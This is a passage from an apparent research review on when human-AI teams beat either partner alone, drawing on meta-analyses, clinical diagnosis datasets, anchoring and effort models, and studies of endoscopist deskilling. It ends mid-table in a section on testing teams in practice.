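The classifier's most probable answers are also not always the best ones to show. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, A, B and C, whose probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. When the answer is A, the expert guesses at random. When it is B or C, the expert gets it right 60% of the time and otherwise says A, but never confuses B with C. Any list built from the most probable answer downwards must include A. The best such list shows all three answers, and the expert is then right 49% of the time. Showing only B and C makes the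 expert right whenever the answer is one of those two, which is 60% of the time. As with Song and colleagues' reversed rankings, the list helps by removing the option that this chooser tends to pick wrongly.

Finding the best list, or even getting reliably close to it, is computationally intractable in general unless P = NP. De Toni and colleagues propose a quick method that builds lists by adding whichever answer most improves the expert's predicted accuracy. The expert's predicted accuracy is never lower with these lists than with conformal ones, and in simulations the lists were close to the best possible. But the prediction depends on a table of how often the expert mistakes each answer for each other one, so a hospital would have to record its doctors' mistakes in some detail before using the method. The improvement would come without either the doctors or the classifier becoming more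 accurate on their own.

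## What experiments find when the human is stronger and when the algorithm is

Few experiments improve one partner while holding the other fixed. Many more measure a person alone, an AI alone and the two together, which shows whether the stronger partner gains from the weaker one. On average, the pair does better than the person alone when the person is more accurate, but worse than the AI alone when the AI is more accurate. Much of this difference comes from the change in benchmark, not from how well people use the AI, so it is a poor guide to which partner to improve.

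### Results from 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three results. The tasks were too varied to compare in percentage points, so the researchers used *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. For example, if people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.5 is a loss of 5 points.

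| Who did better alone | Comparisons | Together, against the better partner | Together, against the human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| AI | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall loss is −0.39 to −0.07. When the human is stronger, the last two columns show the same comparison. Their figures differ only because they come from different statistical models. With a separate model for each group, both figures are +0.39, and the loss with a stronger AI is −0.53.

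The overall loss partly reflects the choice of experiments, since about two-thirds of the comparisons involved a stronger AI. With an even split, the two effects would roughly cancel out. Stronger AIs also helped people more, as the last column shows, but people's improvement was usually smaller than the AI's lead over them.

In an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people had help from an AI that was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone, a result called complementarity. The AI still improved people's accuracy more on the reviews, by 14 percentage points compared with 9 on the birds.

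In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision, so when the human was more accurate than the AI, the more accurate partner nearly always chose last. The results fit the shortlist model's prediction that the more accurate partner should choose last, but they can't show what would happen if the AI made the final decision.

Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, and all three went against the overall pattern. In one, an AI made assessments using feedback from therapists. The therapists were right 75% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time on its own, but with their feedback it was right 93% of the time. In another, an AI with 75% accuracy classified the images on which it was estimated to do better than a person, and people classified the rest. The people's accuracy alone was 67%, and the joint accuracy was 84%. In the third,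 people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The people were the better writers, but their edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries they wrote alone. Three experiments are too few to settle the matter, but the two gains suggest that a stronger AI can benefit from people when it controls how their input is used.

### Problems with comparing across experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues also compared kinds of task and found that combinations did worse than the better partner when people had to choose among options or give a number (g = −0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as a piece of writing, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it came from only 34 comparisons and its confidence interval includes zero. They suggest that creative work includes routine parts that an AI can do as well as a person.

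Another explanation is that people were better than the AI at the creative tasks. In those tasks, the combinations beat the AI alone by 1.07 but the humans alone by only 0.52, so the humans must have been the stronger partner on average. In the decision tasks, the combinations beat the AI by 0.22 and the humans by 0.65, so the AI was stronger. The difference between tasks may therefore largely reflect which partner was stronger. If so, it could disappear as AI gets better at creative work.

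The same problem affects an apparent improvement over time. The average rose from −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 in those from 2023, but the combinations' advantage over the AI alone grew much more than their advantage over the human alone. Later experiments seem to have used AIs that were weaker relative to the people, which would raise the average even if nobody had become better at working with AI.

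Results also vary widely within each group, so knowing who is stronger makes one outcome more likely but far from certain. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Vaccaro and colleagues estimate, the human and AI together would still outperform the AI alone in about three in ten comparisons where the AI is the stronger of the two.

Some of the losses may come from how researchers set up the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical study, people judged 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers, so they had little chance to learn when the AI tended to be wrong. Only 10 papers included conditions with feedback, and the average result was +0.12 with it and −0.17 without it. The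 difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without), but only 24 comparisons had both explanations and feedback. No experiment varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

The meta-analysis also ended before most current AI systems existed. *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find papers and extract their results. It includes 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, but only 171 of them allow a comparison with the AI alone. In those, combinations still did worse on average than the better partner (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). Combinations did better relative to the stronger partner when the human and the AI handled different parts of the work, although the researchers tested many such factors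 and treat the finding as exploratory. The update also examines whether it matters who was stronger, but only for gains over the human alone, so it doesn't retest the difference found in 2024.

### What has to happen when the partners disagree

Averages across experiments don't show how a pair gains or loses accuracy. Campagner and colleagues work this out for yes/no questions by sorting cases according to who was right. Suppose that the final decision always follows the partners when they agree. The pair can then differ from the AI only by siding with the human against it. In a disagreement exactly one of them is right, so the pair gains a case on the AI when the human is right and loses one when the human is wrong. This gives

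joint accuracy − AI's accuracy = P(rightly siding with the human) − P(wrongly siding with the human).

The pair beats the AI exactly when human correction holds. If the AI is the stronger partner, a pair that beats it also beats the human, so human correction is necessary and sufficient for complementarity. If the human is stronger, the necessary and sufficient condition is instead *algorithmic correction*, meaning that when the final decision sides with the AI against the human, the AI is right more often than wrong.

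Even when the human and the algorithm agree, the final decision sometimes differs from their shared answer, as the spinal X-ray study showed. Campagner and colleagues therefore add the cases in which both were wrong but the final decision was right, and subtract those in which both were right but the final decision was wrong. The pair has complementarity if the total is positive when calculated against each partner.

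These conditions restate complementarity in terms of disagreements, so they match the outcome in any dataset. Checking them requires knowing the right answers, but they help locate where a pair loses accuracy.

### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues apply the conditions to seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The percentages below come from their counts. The last two columns show how often the final decision was right and how often it was wrong when it matched either the clinician's first diagnosis or the AI's answer, but not both.

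| Task | AI used | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Sided with human: right / wrong | Sided with AI: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings (ECG) | Simulated | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | Simulated | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | Simulated | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
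| Spinal X-rays | Real | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | Real | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

Complementarity appeared in the three datasets where the human was at least as accurate as the AI, but in none of the four where the AI was more accurate.

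With the knee MRIs, radiologists overruled the AI 440 times. They were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, which left them 36 correct readings behind the AI. They also rejected 11 correct readings on which they and the AI had agreed, and corrected only one shared mistake, which put them another 10 behind. Out of 1,548 readings, they got 46 fewer right than the AI alone.

With the colorectal lesions, the AI was less accurate than the endoscopists, so it was harder for them to improve on their own first diagnoses than on the AI's. They overruled the AI correctly 954 times and incorrectly 251 times, so their final decisions were much more accurate than its diagnoses. They switched to its answer correctly 827 times and incorrectly 540 times, a net gain of 287 correct decisions over their first diagnoses. Where both had been right or both wrong, the endoscopists' changes added a net 72 more.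 Their final decisions were therefore right in 359 more of the 10,580 cases than their first diagnoses, a gain of 3.4 percentage points.

In all seven datasets, clinicians were more accurate with the AI than without it. Their average gain was 3.9 points in the four datasets where they still fell short of the AI alone and 4.8 in the three where they surpassed it, so those who fell short had not generally made worse use of the AI. Clinicians reading heart tracings gained 7.1 points, twice as much as endoscopists assessing colorectal lesions, but fell short because their AI had started 10.7 points ahead. Clinicians who mostly keep their own answers start from their own accuracy, so any net gain counts as complementarity if they were already ahead of the AI, but otherwise they must first make up its lead.

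In the datasets from the four failures, clinicians sided with themselves in 68% to 87% of disagreements with the AI, and they would have been more accurate if they had followed it more. With the knee MRIs, they wrongly rejected the AI's answer 238 times and wrongly accepted it only 21 times. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the four failures a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that clinicians overruled the AI too often.

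Vaccaro and colleagues suggest instead that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Two of the successes fit this explanation. When endoscopists disagreed with the algorithm about the colorectal lesions, they kept their own answer 64% of the time when it was right and 23% when it was wrong. For the spinal X-rays, the figures were 90% and 19%. But for ulcerative colitis they were 78% and 66%, a smaller difference than the 86% and 59% for the heart tracings. The colitis team was worse at judging when to trust the human answer, but succeeded because the people in it were already more accurate than the algorithm.

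The X-ray and colorectal studies are also the only two that used a real AI. In the other five, including all four failures, researchers simulated the AI's answers. Clinicians may find simulated mistakes harder to recognise, which could partly explain the difference between the datasets. The datasets are also not fully independent, because the same pool of clinicians supplied the bleeding, inflammatory lesion and colitis results. The orthopaedists reading X-rays outperformed the AI by only three readings out of 288, so their results are better evidence about equal partners than about stronger humans.

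### Teams that beat a stronger AI

The ophthalmology fellows were less accurate than AMIE when they worked alone, but more accurate than it when they worked with it. Riedl and Weidmann report a larger example from the ChatBench data, where GPT-4o did much better than people working alone, and people working with it did better still.

Kong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from part of the same data because they left out conversations in which GPT-4o recommended no definite answer. Leaving these out raises the benchmark that the teams have to beat. Whether these teams beat their AI therefore depends partly on whether we credit the person for getting a good recommendation out of the model.

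Being able to question the AI may matter. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that teams were 4.6 points more accurate than the better partner on questions that the person and the model would each probably have got wrong alone. They also examined a 2021 experiment in which people saw an AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. These teams still beat both partners on average, but they achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible from always siding with whoever was right. When Riedl and Weidmann allowed for the particular questions used, the teams' advantage held for judging the sentiment of texts but not for logical reasoning.

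People can't misuse an AI's advice if their answers are combined with the AI's without their seeing it. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, reportedly because people and AI models made different kinds of mistakes. This supports combining their answers, but it doesn't show that one doctor can improve on a stronger AI by reading its advice.

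In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a classroom experiment in which 69 people played a game that required a series of decisions about how much stock to order for a shop. Ordering too little lost sales, and ordering too much added storage costs. Each person was to play three games, and the researchers randomly assigned a different kind of help to each game.

| Who placed the orders | Average profit score |
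|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the standard algorithm | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the standard algorithm | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by that language model | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People advised by the language model scored about 10% more than the model alone or people without its advice, whichever did better. In one game, some deliveries never arrived. The standard algorithm kept counting them as stock on its way, and the language model sometimes used its figures, but many players realised that the orders were lost and ordered more. Players also reacted to sudden changes in demand and anticipated seasonal ones. The language model could do all of this too, but it didn't always detect the same things at the same time as the players.

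This is good evidence that two similar partners can help each other, but weak evidence about a much stronger AI. The model's lead of 0.016 is smaller than the margin of error, and the people without the model still had an algorithm's advice. In the game where the model did especially well, pairs did slightly worse on average than their better partner, though the estimated difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

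The average gain also doesn't show that any one person did better than both their own unaided play and the model. The average team could beat both the model and the average person if weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it. Each person played each game only once, so Baek and colleagues couldn't check this directly and instead compared the distribution of scores in different groups. Suppose that 70% of people could do no better than a certain score by choosing the better of their own play and the model's, but only 10% of people working with the model end up at or below it. Then at least 60% must have done better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone.

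By this method, at least 60% of people gained in one game, and at least 30% and 36% in the other two. The two lower figures are less convincing than they look because each group had only about 20 people, and two groups of that size can easily differ by 20 percentage points on this measure by chance. The measure also can't be negative, so chance differences always count as evidence of a gain.

The clearest effect came from how people and the language model divided the work. With the same model, scores were about 0.07 higher when people placed every order than when they only gave occasional guidance. The best arrangement beat the better partner alone by only 0.05.

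### Why the stronger partner may not be the one to improve

None of these comparisons changes one partner's accuracy while keeping the other's fixed, so they don't measure how much improving either partner would help the team. A team can be less accurate than its AI alone and still be more accurate than it would be with a weaker AI, as Kong and colleagues' workers were with GPT-4o.

The clinical counts allow a rough estimate of how much a small improvement in either partner would help. In the knee MRI dataset, one more percentage point of human accuracy would add about 0.84 points to joint accuracy, while one more point of AI accuracy would add about 0.10. Human accuracy adds more because radiologists nearly always kept their answer when it was right, whereas correcting one of the AI's mistakes rarely changes the outcome. If the radiologist was already right, the final decision was probably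 right anyway, and if the radiologist was wrong, they accepted a correct answer from the AI only 16% of the time. These estimates assume that the corrections are spread evenly over the cases the improved partner gets wrong, and that clinicians respond to each kind of agreement and disagreement as they did before.

For colorectal lesions, a one-point gain in AI accuracy would raise the team's accuracy by about 0.46 points, and a one-point gain in human accuracy would raise it by about 0.35, even though the humans were more accurate than the AI and the team was already more accurate than either alone. In the other five datasets, improving the human would help more, whether or not the human was more accurate than the AI. The colorectal study is the only one in which clinicians sided with the AI in more than half of disagreements. In these data, then, it helps more to improve the partner whose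 answer usually prevails in a disagreement, even if that partner is less accurate.

These estimates assume that clinicians would treat a better AI exactly as they treated the old one. They might come to trust it more, which would raise the value of improving it, or they might put in less effort and gradually lose skill. A direct test would train some clinicians and not others, randomly assign the clinicians within each group to a more or less accurate AI, and compare the four combinations.

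## How a more accurate algorithm changes the human's own accuracy

A better algorithm can also change the human's own accuracy, for example by affecting how hard people work or what they learn. For a small improvement, its full effect on joint accuracy is

full effect = direct effect + (human's marginal gain × change in the human's accuracy).

Making the algorithm more accurate affects joint accuracy in two ways. The direct effect is the gain that would occur if the human's accuracy stayed the same. The indirect effect comes from any change in the human's accuracy, and it is negative if the better algorithm makes the human less accurate and positive if it makes them more accurate.

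In the shortlist model with three options and two places on the list, a human and an algorithm that both have φ = 1 reach a joint accuracy of 69.3%. Raising the algorithm's φ to 1.3 increases its solo accuracy from 66.5% to 74.2% and joint accuracy to 71.4%, a direct effect of 2.1 points. If the human then reads cases less carefully and their solo accuracy falls by 3 points to 63.5%, joint accuracy falls by about 0.7 points for each point lost, or 2.1 points in total, and returns to 69.3%. The human's 3-point loss cancels the benefit of the algorithm's 7.7-point gain because the human chooses last.

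How much accuracy a human would have to lose to cancel the benefit of a more accurate AI varies a lot. By the estimates from the clinical datasets, a radiologist reading knee MRIs would have to lose only 0.12 points of accuracy for every point the AI gained, while an endoscopist assessing colorectal lesions would have to lose 1.3.

### Anchoring on the shortlist

Donahue and colleagues model anchoring with a weight, w_a, between 0 and 1. The human's ranking still becomes less probable as its distance from a reference ranking grows, but the distance is now a mixture:

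(1 − w_a) × inversions relative to the true ranking + w_a × inversions relative to the algorithm's ranking.

When w_a = 0, the human's ranking is independent of the algorithm's. When w_a = 1, the human treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth and departs from it only at random.

They prove in Theorem 2 that a fully anchored human choosing from a list of at least two options always makes the pair less accurate than the algorithm alone, however accurate either partner is. Their proof swaps options in both rankings, as in the proof for equally accurate partners, but a shorter argument also works. The probability that a fully anchored human picks the option in a given place in the algorithm's ranking doesn't depend on which option is really best. The best option is more likely to be in first place than in any other, so picking from a lower place reduces the chance of success.

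With three options and φ = 1, the algorithm puts the best option first 66.5% of the time and second 24.5% of the time. The human keeps the first option 73.1% of the time and switches to the second 26.9% of the time. Joint accuracy is 0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.269 = 55.2%, eleven percentage points below the algorithm's accuracy alone.

Donahue and colleagues simulated partial anchoring with five options and equally accurate partners. The pair was more accurate than either partner alone when anchoring was weak or the shortlist was short. With stronger anchoring, showing only one option, which amounts to automation, could be best. The next table gives exact results for three options and a shortlist of two, with both partners starting at φ = 1. The last two columns show the change in joint accuracy, in percentage points, when one partner's φ rises to 1.3.

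| w_a | Joint accuracy | Algorithm improves | Human improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | +2.1 | +5.0 |
| 0.25 | 66.1% | +2.6 | +4.7 |
| 0.5 | 62.4% | +3.2 | +3.8 |
| 0.75 | 58.6% | +3.9 | +2.8 |
| 1 | 55.2% | +4.5 | +2.3 |

Anchoring on the algorithm's ranking lowers the pair's joint accuracy. When the human and the algorithm are each right 66.5% of the time, the pair stops beating either one alone once the anchoring weight, w_a, passes about 0.22. But anchoring also makes a more accurate algorithm more valuable, because the human then anchors on a better ranking. When anchoring is strong, improving the algorithm helps more than improving the human, though at that point the algorithm alone would do better than the pair.

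The table keeps w_a fixed, but people may rely more on an algorithm as its reputation improves. If the improvement to φ = 1.3 also raised an independent human's w_a to 0.25, joint accuracy would be 68.7%, slightly lower than before the improvement.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds. When a human is fully anchored, φ measures only how faithfully they copy the algorithm, not what they know about the options, so they can add only noise. Donahue and colleagues acknowledge that full anchoring means essentially ignoring any other information, which doctors who have examined the patient are unlikely to do. The results also depend heavily on the size of w_a, and the model doesn't show how large it is in practice.

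### Less effort with a better AI

A human who doesn't anchor on the algorithm's answer may still stop checking it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who can either follow an AI's signal about a candidate or spend effort investigating, which always reveals the right answer. The recruiter investigates only when the signal leaves enough doubt.

Suppose half the candidates are good and investigating one costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth. Dell'Acqua's formulas imply that with an AI that is right 75% of the time on its own, the recruiter investigates 80% of candidates and makes the right decision on 99.0%. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the recruiter investigates only 49% and is right on 98.4%. Accuracy rises again as the AI approaches perfection. The recruiter isn't being careless in this example, because the better AI saves more than a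 third of the investigations and lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. An employer who bears the cost of that work would still prefer the better AI.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured each person's mathematical ability, so every decision had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters judged four applications alone and eight with their AI, if they had one, learning the right answer each time. They then judged the other 32 without feedback. They earned their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

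The table covers the last 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without one plus that AI's estimated effect. The ten-point score combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

| AI's accuracy | Recruiter's accuracy | Ten-point score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
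| About 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| More than 99% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did worse with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate. The difference in their decisions is one point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). The difference on the ten-point score is larger, but its statistical significance is borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06). It is safer to conclude that the more accurate AI did not detectably improve the recruiters' decisions.

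The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't quite show that the better AI made people less attentive. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, and the weaker AI made people spend ten seconds longer. All the groups clicked to open parts of an application about equally often. The extra time may reflect more careful thought, or just the trouble of dealing with doubtful advice.

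Most of the weaker AI's benefit went to experienced recruiters, whose accuracy rose by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 for less experienced recruiters. Their independence helped because this AI was often wrong. With the near-perfect AI, experienced recruiters gained less than the others (10.9 points against 16.8) because they overruled it more often, even though it was almost never wrong.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the 85% AI alone would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than ten points, and would even have matched the recruiters who had a near-perfect AI. Collins adds that the AIs' descriptions differed in tone as well as in numbers. One AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, the other as having performed "well" and made "some". The wording could have affected recruiters more than the accuracy did, and repeating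 the experiment with the descriptions swapped would settle whether it did.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employer who can leave a decision to a worker or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants, but the employer may also need the worker to put effort into finding out which option is best. They show that an employer who wants this effort is more likely to leave the decision to the worker, to invest less in the AI's reliability, and to adopt an AI that may be biased.

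An example with invented numbers shows why a less reliable AI could be preferable. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time when it answers, and a worker decides the cases it doesn't answer. The worker is right 90% of the time after studying a case and 50% otherwise, but has to choose whether to study before knowing if the AI will answer. If the AI answers 90% of cases, studying is usually wasted effort. If the worker therefore doesn't study, joint accuracy is 90.5%. If the AI answers only 40% of cases, studying is useful more often, and if the worker does study, joint accuracy is 92%.

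Making the AI less reliable helps only when the employer still needs the worker and has no better way to motivate them to study. If the employer could get the worker to study by paying for the study time or checking that it happened, the more reliable AI would give 94.5% accuracy. An AI that answered every case would give 95% without a worker.

### Why people use very reliable aids badly

As an aid becomes more accurate, a person's corrections can start to do more harm than good, even if the person's habits don't change. Suppose someone catches half of an aid's mistakes but also rejects 2% of its correct answers. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, they fix 5 mistakes in every 100 cases and introduce 1.8, for a joint accuracy of 93.2%. With an aid that is right 99% of the time, they fix 0.5 and introduce 2.0, which lowers accuracy to 97.5%. So when a person and a reliable aid together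 do worse than the aid alone, that isn't evidence that the aid has made the person careless.

In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a simulated face recognition system. The system made them more accurate, and those who trusted it gained more than those who didn't. But neither group was as accurate on average as the system alone, because people missed some of its errors and overturned some of its correct decisions. So more trust helps on average when the system is more accurate than the person, but it also seems to make people more likely to accept the system's errors.

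Too little trust can be just as harmful, as it was for the ChatBench workers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the gap shows that a highly accurate aid may improve the final decision only slightly.

The way an aid presents its advice also affects how well people use it. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, showing people the reasoning behind the advice made them use it more accurately and reach correct decisions faster, with less perceived workload. Showing them the aid's confidence had no net effect. When confidence was low, people rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. In the experiment with coloured dots, confidence helped a great deal when it separated right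 answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so the quality of the confidence signal may explain why the results differ.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a model in which people's dependence on an aid varies with its reliability, the difficulty of the task, how well they can understand what the aid is doing, and whether it recommends an action or only a diagnosis. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people sorted shapes into categories. Correct cues did not make them process the information more efficiently overall, but the aid did help on difficult cases. When the researchers mixed aids of different reliability at random, reliability had less influence on performance, perhaps because people had no steady record for judging how much to trust each aid.

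These experiments measure how well people use an aid, not whether they become worse at the task itself. Finding that out takes longer and requires testing them without the aid.

### Skill loss in colonoscopy

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, ran such a test at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

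The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% before the software arrived to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%.

These three figures give a rough estimate of both parts of the full effect. Switching on the software raised the endoscopists' adenoma detection rate by 2.9 percentage points, compared with their rate without it in the same period. But their unaided rate had dropped by 6.0 points, so even with AI their rate was 3.1 points lower than before. After adjusting for differences between patients, that 3.1-point drop could be due to chance.

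A trial that compares AI days with non-AI days would have found only the 2.9-point benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits in this way, if their endoscopists had already become worse without it. Such a decline probably can't account for all of the benefit, because in one randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain more than twice as large as the drop in Poland.

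The drop may also have other causes. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study included 795 colonoscopies from before the software arrived and 1,382 from after. Detection fell most at the centres where it had started highest, which could partly be regression to the mean. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change. The main result held after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment can't remove an effect of busier clinics.

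Another objection is that the endoscopists may have shifted their attention instead of simply losing skill. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that endoscopists who can rely on software to spot polyps may concentrate more on exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they find. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is off or wrong, and they recommend regular practice without it. This is plausible, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure those other skills, so their study can't show whether any of them improved. In their reply, they describe the study as hypothesis-generating.

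A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

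| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI differed reliably from its rate before.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once people no longer have the software. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on it much, since it did not raise their detection rate, so they may have had little skill to lose. The inexperienced group's results are harder to interpret because some members performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. Sánchez treats the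 Polish result as a signal from a single study, which seems about right. It is a good reason to test people without AI, but not enough to estimate how much skill they will lose.

### When the human gets better instead

The second part of the effect can also be positive, if people learn from the algorithm, but the evidence from colonoscopy is weak. The inexperienced Norwegians found polyps more often after using AI than before, but this advantage almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for who had performed each colonoscopy. The three endoscopists with the lowest detection rates at the start performed few of the later colonoscopies, which raised the group's average. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which endoscopists' detection without AI did not decline after they began using it. Those who were already good at finding adenomas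 improved faster, and the others did not change. However, the good ones might have improved over three years anyway.

Training people about AI differs from training them in the task. Sánchez reports that doctors with AI-literacy training were still misled by wrong advice from a model. Practice with an AI isn't enough by itself either. Dell'Acqua writes that recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI learned to work with it better, but their advantage over recruiters with no AI stayed about the same, at 3.3 points in the first half of the main task and 3.1 in the second. They received no feedback during the main task.

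People seem more likely to learn if they judge a case before seeing the algorithm's answer and then find out what was right. Polyp-detection software often marks the spot while the endoscopist is still searching, and often doesn't provide feedback on what was right. Feedback was associated with better joint results in the experiments that Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined, but this doesn't show that people became better on their own. Skill loss seems most likely when the AI does the same part of the task every time and people expect to have it. Incentives and experience may matter too. A randomized study would give much firmer evidence if it compared people given ready-made answers with people given feedback after an independent attempt, then tested both groups without AI.

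Someone who learns from the algorithm instead of from confirmed answers may pick up its mistakes along with its knowledge, which would limit the gain in joint accuracy. In the model of Steyvers and colleagues, a human and an algorithm that are each right 76.0% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.4, reach 80.1% together. If the human improves to 80.7% and the correlation stays at 0.4, joint accuracy rises to 82.9%. If learning from the algorithm also raises the correlation to 0.7, joint accuracy rises only to 81.0%, and two-thirds of the gain is lost.

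## Where a human-AI team is worth building

On average, human-AI teams in published experiments did worse than the better of the two alone, but many teams did at least as well. An organisation thinking of pairing its staff with an AI therefore has to test its own people and software on its own cases. A good test also shows who is right when the two disagree, which largely determines how they should work together.

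### Testing the human, the AI and the team

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends comparing doctors who have an AI with doctors who don't, instead of comparing the AI with doctors. The recommended comparison shows how doctors and the AI do together, which comparing them with each other can't, but it doesn't show whether the AI would do better alone. A test therefore has to measure the human, the AI and the team on the same cases.

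Those cases should be a random sample of the organisation's own work, because an AI's accuracy varies from place to place. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled a decade of studies and found that AI gave a random scan with cancer a higher score than a random scan without it about 89% of the time. In a new screening programme, that figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%.

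Suppose a clinic tests a doctor and an AI on 1,000 yes/no cases and gets these results:

| Who was right before they conferred | Cases | Team's final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 700 | 700 |
| Only the doctor | 80 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 150 | 80 |
| Neither | 70 | 0 |

The doctor alone was right in 78% of cases, the AI in 85% and the team in 84%. The team sided with the doctor against the AI 130 times, rightly in 60 cases and wrongly in 70, so it finished ten cases behind the AI. That difference could easily be chance, since its margin of error is about 22 cases. Distinguishing a one-point gap of this kind from chance would take roughly 5,000 cases.

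A clinic that stopped there would probably choose automation and save the doctor's time. But in 80 cases only the doctor was right, so the clinic should look for something those cases have in common. Perhaps 50 of the 60 good overrulings, and only 15 of the 70 bad ones, involved patients with an unusual history. If the doctor overruled the AI only for such patients, the team would get 885 cases right, 35 more than the AI. The clinic would have to confirm this on fresh cases, because a pattern found by searching one sample is often weaker in the next.

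| What the test finds | Arrangement to try |
|---|---|
| The AI is hardly ever right when the human is wrong | Human alone |
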